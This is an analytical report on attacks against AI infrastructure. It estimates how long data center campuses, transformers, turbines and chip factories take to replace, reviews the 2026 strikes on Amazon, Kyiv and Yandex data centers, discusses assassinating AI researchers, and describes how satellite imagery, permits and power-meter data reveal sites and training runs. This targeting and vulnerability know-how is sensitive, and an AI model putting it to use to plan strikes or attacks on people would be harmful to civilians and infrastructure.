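Cutting power to each data center campus separately takes at least one attack per campus. Bringing down a regional grid might take fewer attacks, but it would also leave everyone else in the region without electricity.

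Very few companies make advanced chips. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced ones. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate the memory market.

### How long replacement takes

The table gives published times for building or obtaining each kind of target. The campus range comes from GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), and the transformer averages come from a 2025 industry survey cited by Power Magazine. The turbine figure comes from a Mitsubishi Power executive interviewed in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). The chip factory figure is from CNAS.

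| Target | Time to build or obtain a new one |
|---|---|
| Large AI campus | Just over 1 year to about 3.6 years |
| Large power transformer | About 2.5 years on average |
| Transformer connecting a power station to the grid | About 2.8 years on average |
| Gas turbine | Up to 5 years |
| Advanced chip factory | 2 to 4 years, sometimes longer |

The biggest transformers can take up to four years to replace, according to pv magazine (2026), or up to five, according to The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*. By these figures, they can take as long to replace as a chip factory.

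Much of the wait for power equipment, however, is time spent in a queue behind other orders. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the average wait for a transformer at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. In a war, a government could restore the campus's power sooner by taking transformers and turbines that manufacturers had built for other customers, who would then wait longer.

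A government can't quickly replace a chip factory. pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* points out that the clean rooms alone take years to build and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Losing TSMC's staff could also mean losing practical knowledge that a new factory would need.

The surviving factories would have little spare capacity. TSMC's 3-nanometer lines, which make the newest AI chips, have run close to or above their planned capacity since late 2025, partly because the company has postponed maintenance. Customers have booked all of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometer chips, the next generation, through 2028. A government could order surviving factories to make AI chips instead of phone chips, but few could do so if TSMC's were gone.

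#### Refilling a data center with chips

A rebuilt data center needs new chips, and the United States could replace lost chips much faster than China could. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s and Huawei the equivalent of 880,000. At those rates, Nvidia could produce enough chips to refill a campus the size of Colossus 2 in two and a half weeks, while Huawei would need about five weeks to refill its much smaller Horinger campus.

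The difference is larger after a big strike. Half of American AI compute at the end of 2025 was about 5.5 million H100-equivalents, equal to three months of Nvidia's 2026 output. Half of China's was between 0.5 and 1.2 million, equal to 7 to 16 months of Huawei's. These periods assume that every new chip replaces lost compute, and the Chinese figures leave out imports and chips from companies other than Huawei.

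Huawei may not be able to sustain even that rate. Epoch AI assumes that the company will use up its stockpile of foreign memory and chip parts in 2026. If it then has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. At 1 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output, Huawei would need two to five years to replace half of China's compute.

Imports would considerably shorten the time China needs to replace destroyed chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. An American strike would achieve little if Nvidia could then sell China replacement chips.

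If the government gave American owners priority over other buyers, they would probably wait longer for buildings and electricity than for chips. China has more electricity to draw on. Epoch AI (2025) calculates that 30 gigawatts is about 5 percent of the average load on the US grid and 2.5 percent of China's. Waiting for power is expensive even in peacetime. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime.

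### Taiwan

To destroy TSMC's main factories, the United States would have to attack Taiwan, a partner it might otherwise defend and the source of its own chips. Pimpale expects that the United States would then get no new chips for several years, until TSMC's Arizona plants were fully developed. One of those plants is already producing chips, and TSMC plans five more as part of a $165 billion investment.

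China has a stronger motive, because American companies depend on TSMC more than Chinese ones do. But Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory and might prefer to capture the factories intact. Vogt and Kollars expect that Chinese forces might also want to seize and preserve the AI data centers being built in southern Taiwan. Taiwan may have plans to destroy TSMC's factories if China attacks, according to pimpale. An invasion could therefore end TSMC's production even if neither side intended to slow the other's AI.

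The "silicon shield" is the idea that the world's need for Taiwanese chips protects Taiwan. Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* warns that American efforts to move chipmaking home may weaken the shield. Export controls could also weaken it, because the fewer Taiwanese chips China can get, the less it loses if TSMC's factories are destroyed. Huawei's best chip of 2025 used logic dies from TSMC, but its 2026 chips rely much more on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

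China would also gain less by destroying TSMC's plants in Taiwan once the Arizona plants were making many of America's AI chips, because it would then have to strike the American mainland as well to cut off the supply. The danger to TSMC from this motive is therefore probably greatest in the next few years, after China has learned to do without Taiwanese chips but while the United States still depends on them.

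*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts attacks on chip factories and data centers if American or Chinese leaders come to see AI as a matter of national security during a war over Taiwan.

### China's own factories

The United States could attack factories in mainland China without cutting off its own supply of advanced chips. SMIC is the main producer of advanced chips there. A second company, Hua Hong, has reportedly begun making 7-nanometer chips and should reach several thousand wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into chips) a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

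Memory supply currently limits Huawei's output more than SMIC's capacity does. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has three fabs in Beijing and Hefei and plans larger ones in Shanghai, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. All three cities have millions of inhabitants. Chinese leaders would find it hard to distinguish an attack on a factory in Beijing from an attack on their capital.

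Destroying China's more advanced chip factories now would remove little compute, because their output is still small, but it could prevent them from making many more chips later. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) reports that China wants to raise its output of relatively advanced chips from fewer than 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one to two years. Some of the sources it cites say China aims to add another 500,000 by 2030. If China succeeds, an attacker who waits will probably have more factories to destroy.

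China would struggle to rebuild its chip factories because American export controls restrict sales of advanced lithography machines to China, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese equivalents until after 2030. Pimpale, however, thinks China and the United States will probably both have complete domestic supply chains by 2030. Both forecasts could be right if China can make every part of an AI chip itself but its chips remain much weaker than Nvidia's.

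The export controls already do some of what a strike would do. Because of them, SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Bombing SMIC would cause a larger and more sudden loss, but the United States can keep the controls in place without going to war.

### What else would fail

Of the three kinds of target, a data center in open country has the fewest people nearby. Vogt and Kollars report that developers plan to put 67 percent of new American facilities in rural areas. But a strike could still harm people far away, because a campus can have customers anywhere who may depend on it for important work. The American Security Project reports that 60 percent of the operators of US critical infrastructure use AI, and that AI agents already handle complex tasks in health care and emergency response. Backups in other places would reduce the harm, but only if enough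 spare compute survived to run them.

Destroying a campus could also disturb the grid. American data centers have already disconnected unexpectedly from the eastern and Texas grids, which led operators to change how they monitor large users. The American Security Project warns that a sudden change of more than 100 megawatts in one facility's demand could cause failures across connected networks. An attack that shut down a gigawatt campus would cause a much larger change.

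An attack on a shared grid would harm civilians most directly. Homes would lose heating or cooling, and hospitals and waterworks would have to run on backup power. The number of deaths would depend on the weather, how long the outage lasted and how much fuel the generators had. Water systems need electricity and some data centers need water, so a power outage could also interrupt a data center's water supply. The AI campus might meanwhile keep running on its own generators.

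Attacking the public grid to stop AI becomes harder to justify as more data center campuses generate their own electricity. One proposed American campus would have its own nine-gigawatt gas power station. A campus like that could keep running if the public grid failed, so an attacker would gain little by blacking out the region. Destroying the campus's own power station would leave the neighbors with electricity, and replacing its turbines could take up to five years.

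Losing TSMC would harm economies around the world, including the attacker's. During the chip shortage of 2021, which came mostly from misjudged orders, carmakers left nearly finished vehicles on factory lots because they lacked chips that cost only a few dollars. CNAS cites an estimate that the shortage cost the car industry $210 billion that year. Destroying TSMC's factories would remove the main source of advanced chips for phones, computers and networks as well as AI, and no other company could take over its production.

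#### How the victim would read the attack

A strike on a remote AI campus is the easiest to present as a limited attack on AI. But Delaney warns that the victim may see the attack as more serious than the attacker intended, because AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power.

An attack on the grid would be much harder to present as limited. The victim's armed forces and government need electricity too, so officials might think a blackout was the first stage of a general attack. The most extreme option on Delaney's list is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the United States. This would set AI back by years, but it would also damage electronics across much of the country, so no government would see it as an attack on AI alone.

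### Killing researchers

Some authors also consider attacks on the people who develop AI. Delaney lists frequent assassinations of leading researchers as a step between unattributed sabotage and missile strikes on data centers, and pimpale discusses them too. MIRI's summary of the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed doesn't include assassinations.

States have captured, threatened, injured or killed more than 100 nuclear scientists since 1944, according to research cited in *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?* (Frazier, 2025). Israel killed nine of Iran's leading nuclear scientists in June 2025. Frazier, who wants the US government to protect AI experts, thinks a rival might see them as similar targets because a few people have so much influence on the field. For example, about 200 researchers led the progress of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

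Most AI researchers are civilians who work for private companies, and the law of war prohibits deliberate attacks on civilians. Frazier considers the status of researchers who work with the armed forces less clear, since some may count as combatants or as taking a direct part in hostilities. A researcher who improves a general-purpose model for ordinary customers would be very hard to put in either group.

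Assassination would also leave the weights, the chips and the published methods untouched. Colleagues could continue much of the work, with growing help from AI systems. Frazier expects that some surviving experts might leave the field or the country, which would slow the targeted state's AI program. But that state's government could move the remaining researchers to guarded, secret sites, or kill the attacker's researchers in return.

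## What the 2026 strikes on data centers damaged

Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked commercial data centers in 2026, so estimates of strike damage no longer have to rely on modeling alone. The attacks interrupted services used by millions of people, and some of the buildings were still out of use months later. But none of the attacks hit a site that trained frontier AI models, and all three countries were already at war.

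### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran's armed forces and senior leaders in February 2026. Iran responded with missiles and drones against American bases and civilian infrastructure in the Gulf. In early March its drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Another drone struck near an Amazon data center in Bahrain and damaged it too.

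Amazon said the strikes damaged the buildings' structure, disrupted their power and, in some cases, led to water damage from fire suppression (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Banks and payment platforms that relied on the sites lost digital services, according to the Modern War Institute article.

Amazon designs its cloud to keep working when a building fails. It divides each region into several "availability zones," which are data centers or groups of data centers with separate power and networks. A customer with copies in two zones can keep operating if one fails. The UAE region has three zones. Bahrain's region lost a second zone in April and went completely offline.

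According to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026), Amazon announced on September 15 that customers had permanently lost any data they had stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones. The damage in Bahrain affected more zones than the system's redundancy could withstand. Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers had already moved elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

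The half-year outage is a poor measure of how long repairs must take. Half a year is long for a company that planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, but Amazon had little reason to hurry expensive equipment back to a place that Iran might hit again. A government that wanted its main AI campus back would probably pay for faster work, though it would also have to expect further attacks on the repaired site.

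The loss hardly affected Amazon as a whole. Its cloud business took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, right after the strikes, and was on course for a record year. A company with data centers on several continents can lose a region and keep growing, but a similar loss would do more harm to a country with most of its compute at a few sites.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which claimed the attacks, said it had hit Amazon for supporting the US military. In their Modern War Institute article, Vogt and Kollars argue that the strikes were also meant to punish American companies and their customers in the region, and to threaten more attacks if Iran did not get what it wanted. Iran did not list slowing AI development among its reasons.

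About a month after the first strikes, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, and Iran declared 18 technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and Meta, legitimate military targets. Moffet and Travers also mention reported American and Israeli strikes on data centers in Tehran, but much less is public about those.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a data center that OpenAI and its partners are building as the first part of a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a map in the video captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed that the map was accurate. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables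 would be targets if the fighting resumed. The threats against Stargate UAE are the closest any of these wars came to a strike on a leading developer's AI campus.

### Russian strikes on Kyiv

Russia began a series of attacks on data centers in Kyiv in late September. Drones damaged several on September 23, and about 100,000 households in and around the city had trouble with their internet connections. *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that one provider, Utels, lost power at the site that held its core equipment but reconnected most customers within about two hours. Another, Pautina, temporarily lost nearly half its network.

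More strikes followed almost daily. On September 25, an attack damaged a data center belonging to the telecom company Datagroup, whose services kept running from backup sites. The next day, an attack shut down the Cosmonova data center, and several television channels went off the air, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). The New Voice of Ukraine's *Photos show aftermath after Russia destroys another data center in Kyiv* (2026) reports that Russian forces had destroyed a center owned by dline.ua by October 1. Omega Telecom announced on October 6 that its damaged center had stopped operating.

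On October 19, a ballistic missile destroyed a Datagroup data center, and the company ruled out restoring it, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). None of its employees were hurt, although the night's attacks killed at least one person in Kyiv and injured ten. Datagroup's customers again kept their service, which came from backup sites.

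Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia was hitting data centers to disrupt the air raid warning system (h.ua, *Російський удар 19 жовтня знищив дата-центр Datagroup у Києві*, 2026). Russia's own phrase, "mandatory digital detox," suggests that it wanted to cut Ukrainians off from the internet more generally.

These were telecom and hosting centers, some in ordinary office buildings, so we can learn little about AI from their loss, but more about backups. Russia could permanently destroy a building yet interrupt its services for only a few hours, or not at all, if the owner had a working copy of them elsewhere. Ukraine had also put critical government data on servers in allied European countries, where Russia could not bomb it without widening the war.

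### Ukrainian strikes on Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte

Ukraine retaliated two weeks later. Its main target was Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, which runs a search engine, a taxi service, maps, a cloud business and an AI assistant. *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, gives the dates of five strikes on three companies. The descriptions of the effects at the Yandex sites come from the company's own statements.

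| Date | Owner and place | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire, and a complete halt to operations |
| October 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules completely disabled |
| October 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Whole site offline |
| October 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | Hit, with few details from the bank |
| October 18 | VKontakte, St. Petersburg | Hit, with few details from the company |

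Nobody was hurt at Sasovo, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). Yandex had earlier called the Kaluga site its most powerful data center in Russia, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026). The Balakovo site, which the Associated Press calls a data center and AI hub, belonged to Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank. It was still under construction, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, so the attack there probably reduced Russia's future computing capacity more than its current capacity.

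Kyiv described the strikes as retaliation for Russia's attacks on similar targets. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) also places them in a wider campaign to weaken the Russian economy by hitting infrastructure that its largest businesses need. Ukraine had already attacked oil refineries and online retailers' warehouses.

Russians lost access to cloud storage, banking, online shopping, navigation and taxis. Yandex's voice assistant and AI chatbots had lasting problems, and some commercial courts reportedly canceled or postponed hearings. Yandex's shares fell about 4 percent after the second strike. On October 29, the company withdrew its financial forecast for the year, which had included revenue growth of about 20 percent and adjusted earnings of 350 billion rubles (Meduza, *Yandex withdraws annual revenue forecast after Ukrainian strikes on data centers*,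 2026).

#### Why the backups fell short

Yandex had six data centers and had rehearsed for an accident that would disable one of them. Within four days, it lost all or part of three. Redundancy protects against accidents because they seldom happen at different sites at the same time. If each of six centers independently has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given week, the chance of losing at least three in the same week is about one in 50,000. That calculation doesn't apply to an enemy who can reach the sites, because the enemy can disable several at once. Amazon had the same problem in Bahrain.

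Russian law made the problem worse by requiring companies to store data inside the country, which kept Yandex from placing copies abroad, as Ukraine had done. It wasn't immediately clear why the air defenses near the Yandex sites had failed. Nick Reiners, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told the Associated Press that Russia doesn't have enough air defense to cover such a big country.

Most services came back. On November 10, Yandex said it had restored access to 97.16 percent of the customer data in its cloud. It could not recover the other 2.84 percent because of "critical damage to equipment" and because the customers had made no backups on the platform. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the lost data at roughly 100,000 terabytes.

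A frontier developer would be very unlikely to lose its weights this way. The lost data took up 50,000 times as much space as a two-terabyte file of weights would. A developer that keeps even one current copy of such a valuable file at another site would still have it after the bombing. It would lose the hardware, but the evidence from Russia on hardware losses is disputed.

### The dispute over the Yandex supercomputers

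Yandex trains its language models on three supercomputers. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were at Sasovo and Galushkin was at Vladimir, so all three were in buildings that Ukraine struck.

Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) republished an investigation by T-invariant, an independent science outlet, which concluded on October 15 that all three machines had probably suffered serious damage. Four computing specialists explained to T-invariant why equipment could fail even where no flames had reached it. Yandex cooled its halls largely with filtered outside air, which carries soot during a fire. Soot conducts electricity, so particles that settle on a circuit board can cause short circuits, and other products of the fire corrode metal. Cleaning could take months, and Russia might need years to replace ruined Nvidia chips because of equipment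 shortages.

Yandex gave a very different account on October 26. It said the attacks had not damaged its supercomputers and it had moved them to new sites, where they would resume running services and training language models. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) cites a Forbes Russia source close to the company, who said the three machines work independently, so Yandex can put them in different places.

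The claims are easier to compare in order of date.

| Date | Who made the claim | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| October 12 | Experts cited by the newspaper Kommersant | Replacing the damaged equipment at Yandex's sites will take about six months |
| October 15 | Four specialists interviewed by T-invariant | Yandex's computing capacity has suffered serious damage |
| October 22 | Most experts, according to the Associated Press | Repairs could take months, if not years |
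| October 26 | Yandex | The supercomputers are undamaged and at new sites |
| November 10 | Yandex | Critical damage to equipment makes 2.84 percent of cloud data unrecoverable |

The specialists based their conclusions on how such buildings work, so their argument makes damage plausible but doesn't prove it. They acknowledged that a lot depended on the condition of the filters, and that liquid-cooled parts would have been safer in a fire. Yandex had begun to introduce liquid cooling that summer, though the specialists doubted that it had converted all its data centers.

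Yandex knows the condition of its machines, but it also has reasons to reassure its customers and investors and to deny Ukraine a success. Its statement doesn't rule out a long interruption, because even intact machines can be out of service for weeks while engineers take them apart, move them and reconnect them. The supercomputers were not yet back in service on October 26, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026).

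The November evidence confirms that the strikes ruined some equipment beyond repair, but that equipment stored cloud data, so it doesn't settle whether the strikes damaged the three machines. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reported on November 11 that most services were back and repeated Kommersant's estimate of up to six months for full repairs. The best evidence would be a new Yandex model trained on those machines, or a long delay in releasing one that was due.

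#### How much compute was at stake

The dispute is over very little hardware by frontier standards. When Yandex unveiled the three supercomputers in 2021, they had about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips in total. An A100 has a little under a third of the performance of an H100, so the three machines are equivalent to roughly 1,200 H100s, or about a thousandth of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. By the rough estimates for a stolen model, that would be enough to run one for many useful purposes, but it is far too little to develop a frontier model.

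The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race. A Kremlin-aligned university estimated that Russia was already as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. Sanctions and the departure of many engineers had hurt Russia before the strikes.

The effect on Russia could be larger, because it can't easily buy new chips. The facilities that Ukraine hit in October accounted for roughly 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity, according to The Moscow Times. Suppose Russia had permanently lost 11 percent of its AI compute, an assumption that favors the attacker. The simple formula for lost chips would put Russia five to six weeks behind schedule on the day of the strike if its compute had been tripling every year, and about six months behind if its compute had been growing by 25 percent a year. A country under chip sanctions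 is probably closer to the slower rate. The Russian case is therefore a poor guide to the United States, which could replace its lost chips much sooner.

### From cloud sites to an AI campus

Data centers were easy to hit in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes this to their size, fixed locations and interdependent systems. The Associated Press considers them even softer targets than oil refineries. AI data centers share these features, and an AI campus is usually larger than a cloud site and harder to hide, so there is little reason to think its buildings would withstand an attack much better. The Gulf and Russian strikes don't show whether an attacker could reach a campus in the American or Chinese interior. That depends on distance and air defense.

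The damage at most of these sites would not be enough to disable a whole campus. At Kaluga, drones disabled several modules and left the rest of the center standing. A gigawatt campus may consist of many separate halls, and its owner could keep running the ones that survived.

A training run might be more fragile than a cloud service in one respect, since thousands of chips have to work on it together. Losing one hall or the network between halls could stop the whole computation. But developers regularly save their progress during training and can resume from the last saved version on whatever chips remain. Training would then take longer to finish, though no attack has yet shown how much longer.

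Service outages are also a misleading measure of lost computing capacity. Ukraine's drones disrupted life across Russia overnight as payments and maps stopped working. Yandex restored most of the disrupted services within about a month, while a large part of the damaged capacity was still waiting for repair. An attacker trying to stop a training project would care about the lost capacity and would learn little about it from the outages.

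The cases also offer no evidence of how a country at peace would respond to a first strike. Russia had been bombing Ukrainian power stations for years before it attacked data centers, and Ukraine had been bombing Russian refineries. For both, data centers were one more kind of target in a full-scale war. But Ukraine retaliated against Russian data centers about two weeks after the September attacks, which at least suggests that a state that bombs data centers should expect to lose some of its own.

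### Moving, dispersing and burying data centers

Yandex's first defense was to hide its supercomputers, which it moved within 18 days of the first strike. By mid-November its cloud business had opened new availability zones at secret locations and had turned backups on by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. 东方财富网's *俄罗斯Yandex因数据中心遭袭击撤回2026年业绩指引* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, reports that Yandex had invested in reserve capacity and equipment before the attacks and planned no increase in capital spending for the rest of the year.

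A frontier developer could keep similar backups but would find it much harder to move its hardware. Three machines with a few thousand chips can fit into spare space in other buildings, but a campus like Colossus 2 needs about a gigawatt of power, and few places have that much to spare. Its owner could save the chips by spreading them across many sites, but that would break up the cluster.

The UAE has the most ambitious plans. Before the war, it intended to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus on a single 10-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi, with American technology companies as partners. Officials began to reconsider soon after Iran's first attacks. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters about the revision, and four said the project would probably become a network of data centers spread across the country.

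Officials were also considering putting some of the buildings underground. Those holding the most sensitive data, such as military data, could go inside mountains in the north. The redesign includes missile and drone interceptors and equipment to jam drones' electronics. Other likely measures are blast-resistant concrete and more backup systems for power and cooling. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review.

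Reuters could not determine what the changes would cost or how long they would delay the project. The only firm figure is the $30 billion price of the first phase, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE. Epoch AI's $44 billion estimate for a gigawatt site can be used to set a rough limit on the cost of stronger buildings. Everything except the computing hardware accounts for $14 billion of that estimate. If burial and reinforcement doubled this part, they would add $14 billion, raising the total by about a third. That is less than the $30 billion of computing hardware the stronger buildings would protect.

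Air defenses would come on top of this, and dispersed sites are harder to defend. If the UAE divided 5 gigawatts equally among ten sites, an attacker who destroyed one would remove a tenth of the capacity, whereas a successful attack on a single campus might remove nearly all of it. But each of the ten sites would have only a tenth of the interceptors that could protect a single campus, and the attacker could choose where to concentrate. Interceptors are also scarce. The Associated Press reports that the war with Iran has drained American stocks of the Patriot missiles that Ukraine needs against ballistic missiles.

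Dispersal also reduces performance, mostly for training. The UAE wants the campus partly so that its government agencies and businesses can use the most advanced models. That use is inference, which suits a network of smaller sites. A country racing to train the best model would lose more performance by splitting its largest campus. But each of the ten sites in the example would still have about 500 megawatts, more than Huawei's campus at Horinger.

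Hardening data centers may matter as much to investors as to generals. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, called the war an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had presented themselves as safe places to do business. Insurance against war damage in the region has become more expensive. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that cloud companies there can't honestly promise customers that the disruptions won't happen again. Vogt and Kollars report, however, that investors are still putting money into data centers of several gigawatts in Saudi Arabia and Oman, where energy is cheap.

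The UAE's first phase will probably stay where it is, with some added protection from air attack, because construction began in 2025 and the first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026. Dispersal is therefore mainly an option for unbuilt sites. The gigawatt campuses already running in the United States can get better backups and air defenses, but their owners can't bury or disperse them without rebuilding.

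## The intelligence a strike would need

Iran found the Stargate UAE site before anyone had published its location, but threatening a construction site requires little more than knowing where it is. To stop a rival's most advanced AI project, an attacker has to know where the rival's large sites are, which of them the project uses, what the chips there are doing, and how close the project is to a dangerous capability. Public sources cover location well, at least in the United States. They contain less about who uses a site and what runs there, and almost nothing about how close a secret project is to success.

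### Finding the large sites

Large AI data centers are hard to hide because they have to get rid of so much heat. In satellite images, the combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation distinguishes them from warehouses and factories, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch AI's analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat each unit can remove, and use the total to estimate the site's IT power. For one Google building with seven cooling towers, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

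Estimating a site's power from its cooling equipment can fail if the analysts misidentify the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Where they could check their estimates against other evidence, the estimates were usually between 77 and 118 percent of the reference figure. An attacker using such estimates would seldom confuse a gigawatt campus with a 100-megawatt one.

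Public records also describe American data centers. Their backup generators burn diesel, so the owners need air quality permits, which many local governments post online. The permit applications list the number and size of the generators, and sometimes include the owner's name and blueprints of the site.

Smaller sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory studied how well an international agreement could detect undeclared chips. Their paper, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), concludes that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. It cites an image classifier that caught every data center above that size in its sample and missed every one below it. A facility with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, so a site housing the 700 H100-equivalents that could run 10,000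 digital workers on a stolen model would look unremarkable from above.

Electricity records could help identify data centers, which draw power steadily day and night while most commercial buildings don't. But cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and some use hundreds of megawatts. The records also belong to the rival's utilities, which would not give them to an attacker.

Chip sales help estimate how much compute could be at unknown sites. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. A site that large would have more compute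 than Huawei's Horinger campus.

#### Why China is harder to map

Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 percent of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites it covers are American. Chinese substations are often inside a building, which hides one of the three features. Without permits, analysts also can't easily tell how a site will grow.

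Cottier and Bye's study of the Horinger campus shows what images alone can establish. They found nearly identical three-story buildings in three zones and excluded one zone because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. They judged that other buildings were running, based partly on what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower and on colored "ghosts" in an image that indicated turning fans. They could not see the chips, so they inferred the chip models from Huawei's sales. The top of their range for the campus's compute is almost four times the bottom.

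Their search of China's main data center regions found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Three sites of Horinger's size would together have about 240,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk estimates China's total at 2.8 million, including chips rented abroad, with a 90 percent interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The three sites would hold less than a tenth of the 2.8 million, so an attacker who destroyed every Chinese site on a short public list would leave most of China's compute intact.

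The rest is in a very large and poorly measured industry. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a database that, like Epoch AI's, relies on satellite images, according to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. SemiAnalysis's *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 1,000 data centers in China with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts, and notes that published estimates of that capacity differ by a factor of 15. Only some of these buildings hold AI chips. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese research institute's count of more than 250 AI data centers built or announced by mid-2024.

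Intelligence agencies probably have better maps of a rival's data centers than the public does, because they have agents, intercepted communications and better satellites, but how much better the maps are is secret. Epoch AI uses customs data to estimate how many chips each country has. The same data can help an agency judge how much its map is missing, but they don't show which buildings the chips went to.

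### Which site the leading project uses

The company that owns a data center often isn't the one that uses it. ByteDance, the developer of China's most popular chatbot, occupies about a fifth of the country's delivered data center capacity and rents nearly all of it, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Because ByteDance is private, it doesn't publish the accounts a listed company would. An attacker looking for its main project would have to search dozens of landlords' buildings, many of which probably have other tenants too.

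Identifying who uses a data center is difficult even in the United States, where records are much better. Epoch AI lists the user of one large Google-owned site as "speculative." Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from cloud companies, and the arrangement for a given building is often secret.

Military connections are a poor guide to which site the best developer uses. Strider found that 88 of the 856 organizations involved in China's AI data centers had documented ties to the armed forces, the defense industry or organizations under US sanctions. Those ties might help a lawyer argue that a site was a military objective, but the developer closest to superintelligence might have none.

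A government that feared a strike could build several large campuses and keep secret which one its best developer was using. China may have done something similar with its missiles. Independent researchers used commercial satellite images to find new Chinese missile sites, and Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China’s missile program* reports a theory that China wanted outsiders to see them, as part of a "shell game" to conceal how many missiles it had and where they were.

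Intelligence about where an AI project is running can go out of date quickly. Yandex moved three supercomputers within 18 days of the first strike on its data centers. A project that already has chips at a second site can move just by copying its files there.

### What the chips are doing

An attacker who has found the right campus still can't tell from its electricity use whether it is training a new model or serving customers. Training and inference need comparable amounts of power, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). In hourly data, a training run looks like any other large, steady industrial load.

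Faster measurements can distinguish the two. In a training run, thousands of chips compute at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat the cycle about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a test to detect this rhythm at the point where electricity enters a facility. With at least two meter readings a second, the test detected at least 96 percent of training runs that operators made no effort to hide, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases.

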